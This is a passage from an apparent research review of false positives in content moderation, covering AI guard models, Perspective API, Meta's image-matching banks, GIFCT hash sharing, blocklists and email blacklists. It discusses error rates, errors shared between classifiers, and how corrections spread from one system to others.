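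Even so, the guards tended to miss harmful texts rather than flag harmless ones. On rule-breaking messages for social media, OpenAI's service caught 14.7%, Microsoft's 12.7% and Amazon's 27.9%. These results suggest that the over-blocking of hate-related speech in the 2024 audit is a poor guide to how the newer services treat other subjects. The comparison is limited because the two tests used different texts and rules, and a general-purpose service can hardly be expected to know every platform's rules.

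### Film plots as a stand-in for AI-written stories

Most AI products don't produce online comments. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) examined whose stories a filter would block if people wrote fiction with AI. They tested Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Meta's guard model Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt.

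The benchmark has two parts. The first contains 543,859 comments, posts and other short texts from older moderation datasets. The second, labeled "generative AI data", contains 23,722 longer texts: OpenAI's moderation test set, plus summaries of films and television episodes from Wikipedia and two film databases. Most of the second part is therefore human writing that resembles what people might ask an AI model to produce.

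Labelling that many summaries by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers used age ratings. If a film was rated suitable for 13-year-olds, its summary counted as harmless. They then tagged each text with any of nine identity groups it concerned, and calculated for each group

speech suppression = (false positive rate for texts about the group) / (false positive rate for all texts)

A value of 2 means that a system wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as usual. For Perspective and Google, which return scores, the researchers compared median scores instead. The table shows the three systems that return yes-or-no flags.

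| System | False positive rate, short texts | False positive rate, longer texts | Worst-hit group, longer texts | Suppression of that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% | 3% | Men | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | 20% | 6% | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 |
| Claude | 60% | 8% | Men | 2.96 |

Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the longer texts about men, although studies usually find that moderation falls hardest on minorities. Violent plots may explain this result. The researchers read 50 false positives on longer texts from each system, and violence was the most common theme for every system except Llama Guard. It featured in 32 of Claude's 50 and 29 of OpenAI's. If films tagged as being about men contain more violence, a filter that flags violence will block more of them without reacting to men at all. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of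 violent content from a reaction to men. Such a block is a mistake only if the deployer wants to allow violent fiction.

The results for religion are more robust. In a regression that controlled for the other tags, text length and dataset type, every system gave texts about non-Christian religions more false flags or higher scores. In the same regression, longer texts were less likely to be wrongly flagged than short ones. The researchers suspect that the longer texts were easier to judge, since Wikipedia's plot summaries contain little that would offend anyone.

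The systems also flagged groups for different reasons. They flagged texts about disability for self-harm, texts about gay or straight people for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. Mistaking disability for self-harm matters in health products, where both subjects come up often. Some of the Google results overstate the problem, though, because Google's service has categories for ordinary subjects such as health and religion. A high health score for a text about disability is correct, and does no harm unless a deployer uses that score to block text.

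Two results are relevant to whether operators can reduce such errors. Perspective had the smallest disparities, with a worst value of 1.58, which Proebsting and colleagues credit to Jigsaw's long attention to the problem. OpenAI had trained its classifier on template sentences in which only the group's name changes. On a test built the same way, this training brought false flags close to zero for most groups, but the classifier still flagged texts about LGBT people at 3.59 times the usual rate.

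### Guard models in 2026: prompts, reasoning and responses

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so guard models can misclassify that reasoning as well as prompts and responses.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and responses. They took 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from a collection of harmful requests and from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Four AI models answered the prompts, producing 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and response. Two of the models had been altered so that they would not refuse. A little over half of the responses were safe.

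Most guard models did best on prompts and worst on reasoning. On prompts, PolyGuard-8B (unrelated to the similarly named benchmark) had the best balance between false positives and misses. It wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe prompts and missed 9.58% of harmful ones. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on both reasoning and responses. It wrongly flagged 15.77% of safe reasoning and missed 13.65% of unsafe reasoning. On responses, it wrongly flagged 14.76% of safe ones and missed 10.60% of unsafe ones.

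Other guards' errors were largely of one kind. Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 blocked large amounts of safe text, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard mostly erred by letting unsafe text through. But gpt-oss-safeguard could also be oversensitive. In one case it misclassified a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, and flagged the question, the reasoning and the answer.

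Wu and colleagues also tested whether guards could identify the words that justified a verdict, which is roughly what a blocked user would need to contest it. Only three kinds of guard gave explanations. The best of them scored under 15% on a measure of overlap between the evidence it cited and the passages annotators had marked. The measure counts shared words, so it penalizes paraphrasing, but a score this low suggests that deployers shouldn't give users a guard's explanation as the reason for a block without checking it.

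*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, has more useful numbers for ordinary traffic. The guard it describes reads the internal state of the AI model it protects rather than running as a separate model. Its developers compared it with other guards on benign text from Alpaca, a collection of mostly simple instructions with answers, and from WildChat. They also used XSTest and OR-Bench, sets of harmless requests designed to look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table gives the percentage of harmless items that each guard flagged.

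| Guard | XSTest prompts | OR-Bench prompts | Alpaca prompts | WildChat prompts | Alpaca responses | WildChat responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.88 | 7.71 | 0.43 | 13.02 | 0.46 | 3.94 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 10.46 | 4.50 | 0.39 | 9.95 | 0.12 | 1.94 |
| WildGuard-7B | 1.07 | 8.64 | 0.62 | 5.47 | 0.35 | 1.43 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.82 | 8.72 | 0.55 | 14.98 | 1.15 | 10.42 |
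| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.65 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 10.32 | 0.15 | 4.16 |
| PGuard (one version) | 14.49 | 12.77 | 0.37 | 7.14 | 0.14 | 5.16 |

On real conversations, every guard in the table flagged harmless prompts more often than harmless responses, usually by a wide margin. A plausible reason is that an alarming question often gets a calm answer. A deployer that checks both will therefore get most of its wrong blocks from the prompt check. With WildGuard, it would block between 5.5% and 6.9% of harmless exchanges, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap. If it checked only responses, it would block 1.4%.

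The choice of guard matters about as much. Per million harmless responses like those in WildChat, WildGuard would block about 14,300 and PolyGuard about 104,200. Some of these blocks may be justified, since real conversations have no perfect labels. The gap between Alpaca and WildChat can also make averages misleading. *PGuard* reports that its guard flags 3.69% to 5.05% of prompts, depending on the version, when averaged over the two datasets, but the guard flags almost nothing in Alpaca and 7% to 10% of prompts in WildChat.

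### Why these rates cannot be compared directly

Google's 58.4% on reader comments, YuFeng-XGuard's 14.76% on AI responses and its 0.15% on Alpaca are all false positive rates, but they are averages over very different collections of harmless text. If harmless text comes in several types, and type k makes up a share w_k of the collection and has a false positive rate f_k, the overall rate is

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

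The people who build a test set choose what share of it covers each subject. A filter that is bad at sensitive subjects but otherwise very good could score higher or lower than one that makes moderate errors everywhere, depending on how much of the test set covers sensitive subjects.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts on sensitive subjects | 40% | 10% |
| Other harmless texts | 0.5% | 2% |
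| Overall, in a test set where half the harmless texts are sensitive | 20.3% | 6.0% |
| Overall, in traffic where 1% of them are | 0.9% | 2.1% |

A guard model that wrongly flags more prompts than another on a test set can flag fewer in ordinary traffic. In the PGuard comparison, WildGuard wrongly flagged 8.64% of the prompts in OR-Bench and YuFeng-XGuard only 0.30%, but on WildChat the rates were 5.47% for WildGuard and 10.32% for YuFeng-XGuard. A deployer that chose by OR-Bench alone could easily pick the wrong guard for its own users.

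Difficult test sets are still useful because they can show which kinds of harmless text filters wrongly flag, as the swapped names did for hate speech, even though the overall rate on these sets predicts little about traffic. For people who write about those subjects, the rate for their kind of text matters much more than the average. A nurse who uses filter A, for example, needs to know its error rate on medical text more than she needs to know that it gets 99.1% of all harmless traffic right.

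Balanced datasets make precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, look far better than it would be in ordinary traffic, though they don't by themselves change the false positive rate. On TRACE, where 45% of responses were unsafe, YuFeng-XGuard's precision was 83%. If only 0.1% of responses were unsafe and the guard's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to 0.6%. With the guard's lower false positive rate on WildChat responses, it would be about 2%.

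The tests also use different standards for what counts as harmless. People labelled most of the texts that Hartmann and colleagues used, Proebsting and colleagues relied on film ratings, and Wu and colleagues took a majority vote of three AI models. Settings affect the results too. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and the PGuard comparison counted that label as unsafe. A deployer that lets controversial texts through would see fewer false positives than the table shows.

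### Does changing supplier help?

The choice of classifier can clearly change the average false positive rate. On the same texts, the highest rate was anywhere from about twice to more than thirty times the lowest. A person whose text is already blocked faces the narrower question of whether the next classifier will block it too.

Hartmann and colleagues sent the same datasets to all five services but report each one's errors separately. So do Proebsting and colleagues. Neither team counts how often several services wrongly flagged the same text, but the separate rates limit how large that overlap can be. The share of harmless texts flagged by all five services can't exceed the lowest false positive rate among them. That rate was 3.3% on Civil Comments, so at least 96.7% of the harmless comments would have got past at least one service. On HateXplain, the lowest rate was 41.1%.

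Error rates sometimes also set a minimum for the overlap between two services. Google flagged 76.8% of the harmless posts in HateXplain and Microsoft flagged 61.2%. These add up to 138%, so the two must overlap on at least 38% of the posts. Someone who moved from a forum that used one service to a forum that used the other would often have had the same post blocked again. The choice of alternative also matters. Hartmann and colleagues print some purely descriptive sentences that every service except Perspective classified as hate speech.

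The PGuard paper includes a small measurement of how often a second guard model repeats the first one's errors, which is closer to what a blocked person would want to know. The developers sent every response that PGuard flagged to a second guard, which reasons before it decides. PGuard flagged 0.215% of benign Alpaca responses. The second guard cleared about three quarters of these wrong flags and still blocked the other 16 responses, or 0.056% of the total. If the two guards' errors had been unrelated, the second would probably have repeated very few, since the guards in the table flag at most about 1% of such responses. Sixteen responses are too few for a firm estimate, and some of them may really have been unsafe.

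### Correlated errors between models

Larger studies of overlapping errors exist for general language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Questions that both got right were left out because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being correct.

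One dataset had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

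Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second, after allowing for accuracy and other differences. But accurate models also tended to agree even when their companies and designs differed. A customer who switches from one leading supplier to another may therefore gain less variety than expected. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

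They also simulated a hiring market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms use the same model, three quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. When the firms used 20 different models, that figure fell to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% expected if each firm chose independently at random. Some of the applicants whom every firm rejected may have been unsuited to the job.

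None of these models was acting as a safety classifier, but there are reasons to expect guard models to overlap too. Of the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested, eight are adapted from Alibaba's Qwen models and six from Meta's Llama models. A deployer that switches from Meta's Llama Guard 3 to NVIDIA's NemotronGuard is still using a guard built on Llama. Early versions of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma were also trained partly on the same public dataset of human preferences.

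A test can miss errors that the tested model shares with the models that mark its answers or label the test data. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It often overrated models from its own company the most. TRACE's labels come from three AI models, one of them a Qwen model. If all three mistake a harmless clinical text for a dangerous one, the benchmark records the text as unsafe, and every guard that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. Guards built on Qwen did best on TRACE, and shared errors may account for part of their lead, though nobody has tested that.

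### The objection about baselines

Jo and colleagues, who include one of the authors of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, dispute what such agreement shows. Random guessing among wrong answers is a weak baseline, because on many questions one wrong answer is much more tempting than the rest. Kim and colleagues themselves note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and some questions harder. As the last section described, most of the excess agreement in the dataset of 14,000 questions disappeared once Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty. They did this with a standard model from educational testing:

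probability that model j gets item i right = σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. An item is one answer option, so the formula can account for a tempting wrong answer. Only agreement beyond what the formula predicts counts as excess.

Suppose two filters see the same million harmless texts. Each filter wrongly blocks 40% of the 20,000 texts that are hard to judge and 0.2% of the other 980,000, and within each group the two filters err independently. Each filter then blocks 9,960 texts, or about 1%. If their errors were independent across all million texts, the filters would share about 99 blocked texts. They actually share about 3,204, so H, the homogenization measure from the last section, would be about 32. Measured against a baseline that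 accounts for difficulty, there would be no excess overlap.

Allowing for more factors doesn't settle the matter either. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so finding no excess agreement is weak evidence that models are independent. The result also depends on which models are included. Like OpenAI's models in the last section, 40 income-predicting classifiers of one type seemed unrelated until the researchers added other types to the analysis.

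Jo and colleagues still see signs of some real monoculture. In a collection of 451 mostly open models, even a baseline with two kinds of ability left a pattern unexplained. The models fell into two clusters that seemed to follow their makers and model families rather than their strengths in particular subjects. The researchers advise others to justify their baseline in advance, include a varied set of models, and check whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines.

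For a deployer that is thinking of switching, though, the most useful figure needs no baseline. It is the share of one classifier's wrong blocks that another classifier repeats:

repeat rate = (harmless texts that both block) / (harmless texts that the first blocks)

In the example, this is 3,204 out of 9,960, or 32%, so switching would unblock about two thirds of the texts that the first filter wrongly blocks.

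Researchers could calculate repeat rates for some commercial services without sending new queries. Proebsting and colleagues have published their benchmark data, which includes the answers of all five systems for each text.

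## Case reports: Perspective API, image-matching databases and shared user blocklists

Testing can show a deployer how often a classifier is wrong, but not how long a particular error lasts or who eventually corrects it. Some of the best evidence on those questions comes from older, widely used systems: a toxicity classifier, databases of banned images, and lists of users to block. In each case, one party's judgements took effect in many places, though none of these systems was built to filter a chatbot's answers.

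### Perspective API as labeller, filter and judge

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

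Researchers came to depend on Perspective too. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective against other people's labels. They used it to measure toxicity in online discussions in 50 papers, to filter language models' training text in 29, and to evaluate language models in 61. The remaining 18 papers were critiques.

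These uses can feed into one another. Suppose Perspective gives a score of 0.8 to a harmless sentence in African-American English, a dialect it flags too often, and everyone flags text that scores 0.7 or higher. A research team that labels a dataset with Perspective records the sentence as toxic, and a classifier trained on that dataset learns to flag similar sentences. An AI developer runs Perspective over its training text and deletes what it flags, and so trains its language model on less of the dialect.

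Someone then uses Perspective again to check the results. The new classifier is marked correct for flagging the sentence because its label matches Perspective's. A language model that writes a similar sentence gets a worse toxicity score. The error has passed every check without anyone asking a human reader about the sentence.

Each step in the loop has happened. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective. Researchers also used its scores to label RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for testing whether language models produce toxic text, and then to grade models on it. But Hartmann and colleagues inferred the loop from published uses and known biases. They did not measure how many errors passed through the whole loop, so the size of the harm is unknown.

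The loop also limits the effect of correcting an error at its source. If Jigsaw corrected the score for that sentence, publishers who query Perspective would get the new score at once. But the old label would stay in the dataset, and the classifier trained on it would keep flagging the sentence. A product can therefore repeat Perspective's errors even if its deployer has never used Perspective. A user whose text is blocked by that product would have little chance of tracing the mistake to Jigsaw, and complaining to Jigsaw would not change the product's classifier.

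### What unannounced retraining did to results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which was reasonable, since slurs and coded language change. But customers could not pin a version, and there was no changelog. Jigsaw announced updates only in a discussion group and said it could not announce every one.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a set of benchmarks, so a developer could have moved up or down that ranking without changing its model.

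Many of those changes may have been corrections. The audit of five moderation services described earlier found that Perspective wrongly flagged few reader comments in 2024, so retraining may well have helped people whose harmless comments it used to block. But no one outside Jigsaw could tell the corrections from new mistakes. A newspaper that had chosen a threshold for its comment section might suddenly have started publishing or hiding different comments, with no way to learn why.

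Customers also lacked information they needed to use the scores well. Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that 70% of such comments in ordinary traffic were toxic. Jigsaw also did not document who had labelled the training data or what instructions they had followed, so researchers could show that Perspective was harsher on some groups but could not work out why.

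Jigsaw was still more open than most of its competitors. It published model cards, training data and tests of its classifier's bias. Hartmann and colleagues warn that Perspective's many documented faults do not mean it is worse than services that outsiders cannot inspect.

### The closure of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct migration support. It stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

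This closure is more orderly than those of some email blacklists, which began listing every address when they shut down. Deployers still have to find another classifier and choose new thresholds, since a score of 0.7 can mean something quite different from one classifier to another. The new classifier may also repeat some of the old errors. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

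After the closure, nobody will be able to check a past score by resubmitting the text. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but this archive covers only texts that someone scored before the closure. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to annotators. With the models, outsiders could at least investigate an error that survives in other systems.

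### One cartoon in a matching bank

An image-matching database is simpler than a classifier. The operator uses a function to turn each known image into a short string called a hash, and stores the hash. When someone posts an image, the software computes its hash and looks for a match. Perceptual hashing gives similar images similar hashes, so a copy with a watermark can still match. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American civil liberties group, explains that such a system can detect only images that someone has entered. Its errors therefore come mostly from wrong entries, faults in the matching software, or acceptable uses of a rightly banned image.

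Meta keeps many such databases, which it calls Media Matching Service banks. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. In January 2022, Meta removed the post because it matched an image in a bank covering criminal organisations. The post had three views, and nobody had reported it.

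The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but cited its policy on violence and incitement instead of its policy on dangerous organisations. He then went to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the cartoon again, found that it broke no rule, and restored the post about a month after removing it.

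The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that other users who posted the same image had appealed 215 removals, and that Meta's reviewers found the cartoon acceptable in 210 of those cases (98%). Meta corrected these removals one at a time but left the image in the bank, so the software kept removing new copies.

Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board said only that the number was significant, even for a company of Meta's size. After the Board took the case, Meta reversed the remaining removals and any strikes and restrictions users had received because of them.

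The user who got the entry removed was presumably one of the five whose appeals failed. If a reviewer had restored his post, he would have had no reason to go to the Board. An appeals process that works well for individuals can hide an error in the shared database, because users stop complaining once their posts are restored.

### Why the safeguards did not work

Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter a bank under its dangerous organisations policy. It also had automatic alerts for banked images that went viral and for those whose removal users often appealed successfully. Both kinds of alert were active for this bank.

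Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had entered the cartoon by mistake, but the Board's decision does not explain why the second reviewer missed the error. Two people with the same instructions and little time may misread a political cartoon in the same way, just as two classifiers can make the same mistake.

Around the time of the removal, the number of removals and successful appeals did trigger an alert to Meta's engineers. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the image and taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams that could do this. Meta said some delay was normal but did not say when it would have acted.

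By then, the evidence against the entry was overwhelming. Suppose reviewers side with the user in 10% of appeals even when an image does break the rules. If they decide independently, the chance that the first five appeals all succeed is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. For the cartoon, with its 98% success rate, the chance was about 89%. A rule that paused an entry after five straight successful appeals would probably have stopped the removals more than 200 appeals earlier, and would rarely have paused a correct entry.

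The Center for Democracy & Technology had worried that moderators would be harsher on a post if they knew it matched a banned image. That may have happened in the case that reached the Board, but reviewers overruled the match in nearly all the other appeals. The reviewers' judgement was mostly good, but the process failed because restoring a post did not change the database entry that had caused its removal.

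Software faults can do similar damage even when the database has no wrong entries. In the first quarter of 2022, Meta restored more than 413,000 pieces of content that it had flagged because of a bug in its matching technology.

### The Board's recommendations and what Meta has done

The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images that draw many appeals, many of them successful, to limit the time it takes to remove wrong entries, and to publish the rate of wrong entries for each content policy. The table shows Meta's replies from November 2022 and the latest status of each recommendation.

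| Recommendation | Meta's reply in 2022 | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess entries with many successful appeals | Accepted in part | Complete |
| Set time limits for removing wrong entries | Accepted in part | Complete or in progress, depending on the document |
| Publish error rates for each policy | Refused | No further updates |

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status page updated in June 2026, applies the label "complete" even to recommendations that the company has carried out only partly and will not report on again. The page still lists the time limits as in progress, while Meta's report on the second half of 2025 lists them as complete.

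Meta has nevertheless made changes that address what went wrong. Its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, described an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on an image after a few successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Some teams already had it, and Meta expected more to adopt it. The reply also described "ignore" banks, which hold acceptable images so that other systems do not remove them by mistake. These banks are useful because deleting a wrong entry would not stop another reviewer from adding the image again.

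Meta (2023) told the Board in a quarterly update that, by May 2023, some teams required at least three reviewers to agree before an image entered a bank. Some teams also had staff check successful appeals for images that matched the same wrong entry. Meta planned to automate that work that year so that wrong entries would be removed sooner after a successful appeal.

The most important change came in the second half of 2024, about two years after the Board's decision, when Meta reported a system that detects when a banked image is matching a large amount of acceptable content. The system suspends action on the image until someone has reviewed it, which Meta expects its teams to do within 36 hours. The suspension matters more than the deadline because it stops removals even if nobody reads the alert. With the cartoon, an alert went to people who did not act on it, and the removals continued.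 The drawback is that a correctly banned image may circulate for a day or two after a false alarm.

In June 2025, the Board asked for a similar system for symbols linked to dangerous organisations, such as the kolovrat, a type of swastika that neo-Nazis and some pagans use. Meta replied in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) that the existing system already covers everything in the banks for its dangerous organisations policy, under which it had banned the cartoon.

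A system that relies on appeals or on large numbers of matches to find errors will still miss wrongly banked images that few people post and even fewer appeal. Stopping future removals also does not restore posts that were already removed. At the end of 2024, Meta was still working on guidance for restoring posts wrongly removed because of its banks.

Outsiders also can't easily judge how well any of this works, because Meta refused to publish error rates. It argued that figures for individual banks could confuse people, since a later stage of moderation may correct an earlier mistake. That is a fair objection to reading the figures in isolation, but Meta could have published them with the number of mistakes that later stages corrected.

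The Center for Democracy & Technology had wanted Meta to tell users when a match caused a removal, and to let them appeal against the database entry as well as the removal of their own post. A user who won an appeal against the entry would protect everyone else who posted the same image. The Board's three recommendations did not include this proposal.

### Databases shared between companies

Only Meta used the database that held the cartoon. Meta also ran it, employed the reviewers, heard the appeals and controlled the posts, yet the correction still did not reach the cartoon's entry. When several companies share a database, the same correction also has to pass from one company to another.

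The best-known hash-sharing database for terrorist content belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an organisation of technology companies. Members add hashes of images, videos and other files, with labels that describe the content and the group behind it. Other members check files on their own platforms for matches. According to GIFCT (2025), the database held about 390,000 distinct items in 2023, up from the 320,000 that the Center for Democracy & Technology cited in 2022.

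Entries in GIFCT's database must meet criteria that are narrower than most companies' own rules on extremism. The criteria first covered material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT later added recordings that attackers make of their own violence, then attackers' manifestos and links to places that host such content. The Colombian cartoon would probably not have qualified.

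The one way GIFCT describes to dispute an entry is a feedback function, where members can record whether they agree with the labels and whether the item meets the criteria. The feedback is meant to improve later assessments across the network. GIFCT's description includes no number of objections that would suspend or delete an entry, no deadline for a response, and no role for the person who posted the file. That person can appeal only to the platform that removed it.

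Suppose one member adds a news broadcast to the database by mistake, and ten platforms remove copies of it. A journalist appeals to one of them and wins. That platform restores her post, but the other nine don't find out about the error unless one of its moderators also records an objection in the shared database. Each platform sees only its own appeals. If the 215 appeals over the cartoon had been split evenly among ten platforms, each would have received 21 or 22, and a warning triggered by 50 appeals would not have gone off at any of them. To detect such errors early, the database's operator would have to collect appeal results from all its members.

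GIFCT seems to know that the feedback function needs more use, and in 2023 it held workshops to get more members to use labels and feedback. GIFCT (2022) also reported on its first review of a sample of hashes. Such a review can find errors that no user has appealed. A working group later examined the criteria for entries, and according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, the organisation planned to carry out recommendations on accuracy and transparency in 2025.

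GIFCT members decide for themselves what to do with a match, so one platform can delete the file while another sends it to a moderator. This discretion matters because many disputes involve correct entries. A video of a massacre may belong in the database and still be legitimate in a news report or as evidence of a war crime. Deleting the hash would be the wrong remedy because it would also let through copies that glorify the attack. Only the platform can see how someone has used the video, so only the platform can correct that kind of error. Automatic removal is easier to defend for images of child sexual abuse, because context rarely excuses them.

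Governments can make these errors more harmful by pressing platforms to remove content faster, because a platform with an hour to act on a match has little time to check whether the post is journalism. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) warns that such pressure can turn useful databases into a risk to free expression, privacy and due process.

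### Blocklists on Twitter

In the mid-2010s, Twitter users who faced organised harassment began to share blocklists, which automatically blocked every listed account for anyone who subscribed. Volunteers compiled some of these lists by hand, and software compiled others. Good Game Auto Blocker, a response to the GamerGate harassment campaign, listed accounts that followed more than one of a few prominent accounts linked to the campaign. That rule was quick to apply and needed no judgement about what anyone had written, but it also caught journalists and researchers who followed those accounts to study them.

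A curator who judges each account by hand can avoid that kind of error. But people disagree about what counts as harassment, so even a perfectly careful curator would list some accounts that some subscribers would not have blocked.

How users obtained a blocklist determined whether they could receive corrections to it. Block Together let people subscribe to someone else's list and have later additions and removals applied to their own accounts. From 2015, Twitter also let users export their blocks as a file and import other people's. An imported file was a fixed copy, so if the curator later removed an account listed by mistake, everyone who had imported the earlier file went on blocking it. The listed person could not easily find those users, who had no particular reason to check for changes. Downloadable guard models and datasets that contain Perspective's old labels have the same weakness.

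### Bluesky's labeling services

Since March 2024, Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has let anyone run a labeling service, which attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. Users choose which services to subscribe to and decide for each label whether to hide the content, show a warning or ignore the label. However, users of the official app cannot unsubscribe from Bluesky's own moderation service.

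A labeled person can appeal in the app by selecting the label and explaining what is wrong with it. The appeal goes to the service that applied the label. If the service agrees, it publishes a retraction, and the label disappears for all its subscribers. One successful appeal therefore corrects the error at the source, which did not happen for the Colombian cartoon even after 210 successful appeals.

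The design's weak point is that people can be labeled without knowing it, because the app loads labels only from services they subscribe to. People who distrust a labeling service are unlikely to subscribe to it, though they may be the ones it labels most. The design also does not require independent services to answer appeals, meet deadlines or let anyone else review their decisions. Many of these services depend on a few volunteers. The main protection for a labeled person is that subscribers can easily leave a careless service, but they may never find out that it is careless.

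## Measurements and malfunctions of email blacklists

A careless email blacklist is easier to expose than a careless labeling service. Anyone can look up an address in a public blacklist, so a researcher who can see a network's incoming mail can count the legitimate messages that come from listed addresses. The worst malfunctions are also well documented, because thousands of mail administrators notice them on the same day.

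### Four blacklists on an academic network

Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (2008), in *Shades of Grey*, checked four blacklists against the mail reaching an academic network of more than 7,000 computers. Over about ten days in June 2008 they copied the traffic at the network's gateway and recorded 1,074,508 delivered messages. SpamAssassin, at its default threshold of 5.0, classified about 80% of them as spam. The researchers then looked up the sending addresses in each blacklist.

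| Blacklist | Spam from listed addresses | Legitimate mail from listed addresses | Legitimate sending addresses on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| SORBS | 35.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| SpamCop | 65.1% | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Spamhaus | 63.7% | 0.6% | 5.2% |

SORBS had by far the highest false positive rate. A mail server that rejected all mail from addresses on the list would have refused roughly 20,000 legitimate messages in those ten days, while catching only about a third of the spam.

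The figures in the last column are much worse than those in the column before it because ten servers sent about 80% of the legitimate mail, and most of the wrongly listed addresses sent very little. Spamhaus's false positive rate was 0.6% by message and 5.2% by sending address. The second figure matters more to a charity that runs its own small mail server.

SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus mostly made different mistakes. Of the legitimate mail, 8.5% came from addresses that only SORBS listed, 1.5% from addresses that only SpamCop listed, and 0.4% from addresses that only Spamhaus listed. SORBS and SpamCop both listed the senders of another 0.8%. Independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 0.2%, so H, the homogenization measure, was nearly 4. But the repeat rate was low, with SpamCop repeating about 8% of SORBS's errors and Spamhaus about 2%. Someone wrongly listed by SORBS could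 usually still write to people whose mail servers used a different list.

In the same data, rejecting mail from any address on at least one of the three lists would have stopped 78.9% of the spam and 11.4% of the legitimate mail. Requiring two listings would have stopped 63.8% of the spam and only 1.0% of the legitimate mail. Spamhaus alone did about as well, stopping 63.7% of the spam and 0.6% of the legitimate mail, so requiring lists to agree adds little when one is much better than the others.

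### How far to trust these rates

Nobody read the million messages, so the results depend on SpamAssassin's labels. Sinha and colleagues tested SpamAssassin on four hand-sorted mailboxes and found that it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of legitimate messages and missed about 5% of spam. Because there was four times as much spam as legitimate mail, missing 5% of the spam on the whole network would mean that about a fifth of the messages labelled legitimate were really spam. Some of the blacklists' apparent errors would then have been correct decisions.

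Sinha and colleagues doubt that spam missed by SpamAssassin explains most of the errors. The blacklists agreed on most of the spam they caught, so they should also have agreed on the spam SpamAssassin missed, but they rarely agreed on the messages counted as errors. However, SpamAssassin's standard rules add points for listings on some of these blacklists, and the paper does not mention switching those rules off. If they were left on, a message from an address on two lists was more likely to be counted as spam and not as an error. The blacklists may therefore look more accurate, and more independent of one another, than they were.

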